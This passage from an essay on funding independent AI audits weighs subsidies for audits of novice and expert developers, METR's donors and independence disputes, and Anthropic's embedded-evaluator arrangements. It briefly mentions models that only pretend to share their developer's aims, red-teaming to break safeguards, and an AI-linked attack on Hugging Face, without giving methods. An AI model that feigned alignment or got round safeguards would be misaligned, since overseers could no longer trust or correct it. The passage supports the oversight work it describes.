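If the fund buys each of the five developers four $500,000 audits a year, each developer receives $2 million worth of audits. The largest developer then pays $8 million and subsidises the others by $6 million. It may also be the most expert, and could reasonably object to paying to find faults in its competitors' models.

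One reason for large developers to subsidize a novice's audit is that a novice's accident could hurt the whole industry. Suppose an unsafe release by a novice would lead to emergency rules that cost the largest developer $50 million. In the worked example, an audit prevents an unsafe release 18% of the time, so auditing that novice is worth $9 million to the largest developer, more than its whole levy. But it would still rather have another large company pay, so the subsidy is unlikely unless companies are required to contribute.

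A second reason is that money spent on audits does more good where developers know less. In the worked example, auditing the novice adds $17.2 million to social welfare, while auditing the expert adds only $1.08 million, even if a rule requires the expert's model to pass both tests.

A fund should still consider auditing expert developers, because the comparison assumes that both developers' models have the same stakes. If the expert's model could do about 16 times as much good and harm as the novice's, auditing either one under the same rule would be equally valuable. The difference in stakes between the leading developers' models and a small company's may well be larger than that. A fund should therefore look at both the stakes and the developer's knowledge instead of dividing its money equally.

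The best objection to the subsidy is that free audits could keep novices ignorant. A novice with no audit would gain $4.6 million from building an internal test as good as the auditor's. With a free audit, the internal test adds only $180,000. If the test costs $1 million to build, the novice will build it only if there is no subsidy.

Skipping the internal test might save money at first, because the audit costs half as much. But the fund would have to pay again for each new model, and the developer would never gain the experience it needs to understand the auditor's reports. As a sensible compromise, the fund could pay the full cost of a developer's first audit, half of the second and little after that, with exceptions for companies too small to employ testers. It could also pay for training and repairs.

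### METR's money

Donors can act much faster than a legislature and don't need anyone's agreement. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It plans to use the money to study what AI systems can do autonomously, track whether AI is speeding up its own development, assess companies' monitoring systems and investigate incidents. The sum is close to a year's funding for the UK AI Security Institute and would pay for about seven rigorous investigations at $10 million each.

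METR's supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, large foundations such as Pew and Packard, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR refuses money from AI companies, and says independent funding has let it choose the most promising research and helps keep its findings accurate.

Staff pay is a large part of why METR needs so much money. METR explained in its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. To judge these arguments, METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, so it competes with the developers on pay. Donors and governments have to fund the same salaries, but a charity can usually raise its pay more easily than a civil service can.

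METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In the same appeal, METR said it was open to gifts from AI companies' employees, as long as senior decision-makers were excluded and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations from frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. This removes a source of conflicts of interest, because many of these employees own shares in the companies METR assesses.

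METR still uses free tokens from developers, though in principle this is the easiest tie to end. The tokens for its Hugging Face investigation would have cost $400,000, a small part of $71 million. But METR also uses free tokens in its everyday research and engineering, and paying for all of them could take a much larger share of its budget. A pooled fund could buy tokens from developers at the normal price and give them to auditors, so that no auditor owed a particular developer for them.

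Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient for a system of audits that has to keep growing. Donors also choose which risks their money is used to study. A donor who worries about AI taking over may pay for a thorough study of deceptive models and give nothing to study addiction to chatbots, even if the public wants both studied.

### The dispute over METR's independence

SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, and raises several separate objections.

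The first concerns donors' investments. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the research centre from which METR later separated. Gyges says METR has since mostly cut the tie, but that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the donors expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

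Even if the suspicion is right, this conflict is weaker than the one a fee creates. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might lose money because of a harsh report, but METR has many other donors. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it was about 14% of it. An auditor would have much more reason to please a client that provided half of its income and could cancel the contract next month. The concern would be more serious if most of METR's large donors had made their fortunes from the same few AI companies.

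Gyges' objection about social ties is harder to dismiss. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such close relationships to a client. Curi adds that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

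Changing who pays would not remove these ties, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked together. An auditor could keep people with close ties off a particular assessment, but if it excluded everyone with friends at an AI company, it might have few experts left. METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust a report, though most cannot tell how much a friendship affected it.

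Critics also suspect METR of opposite biases. Gyges thinks it is too close to Anthropic to be tough on the company. Curi reports criticism of evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members fear an AI catastrophe, which would give them a reason to exaggerate the danger. Both biases are possible, and they don't cancel out, since an auditor could be too gloomy about AI in general and too generous to the company it likes best.

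METR's conduct gives some evidence against the charge of leniency. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor that wanted only to please Anthropic would have left this out, though METR may still have been gentler elsewhere.

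Gyges' last two objections are about capacity and power. METR has about 35employees, while Anthropic has thousands. And if METR annoys Anthropic, the company can end its access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

This is the strongest part of Gyges' case. Brundage and colleagues also argue, about the field as a whole, that auditors who depend on a developer's cooperation may feel pressure to avoid findings that would lose them access to its next model. Donations can't solve this problem, but a law or a binding contract could guarantee access.

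### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October 2026, reduces some of this dependence. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools. METR will publish its conclusions, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, which may include the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

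Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why auditors want to work inside the company. Auditors used to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A developer may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The risk then depends partly on how well its staff monitor the model, which an auditor can see only by being there at the time. Apollo wants to do more of this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

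Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in the capabilities of frontier models and in how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the Accenture team, which comes from its specialist AI business, Faculty, will try to break models' safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

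Anthropic could also help show whether it matters who pays. Donors fund METR's work with Anthropic, while Anthropic pays Accenture. This resembles the period in the 1970s when bond issuers paid Moody's but not S&P. If METR and Accenture each assessed the same models without seeing the other's work and published their findings in the same format, outsiders could see whether the evaluator that Anthropic pays was more lenient.

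The comparison would be imperfect, because the two organisations have different skills and Anthropic chose both of them. Separating leniency from chance would also take many assessments. But the comparison would cost little more than Anthropic already plans to spend.
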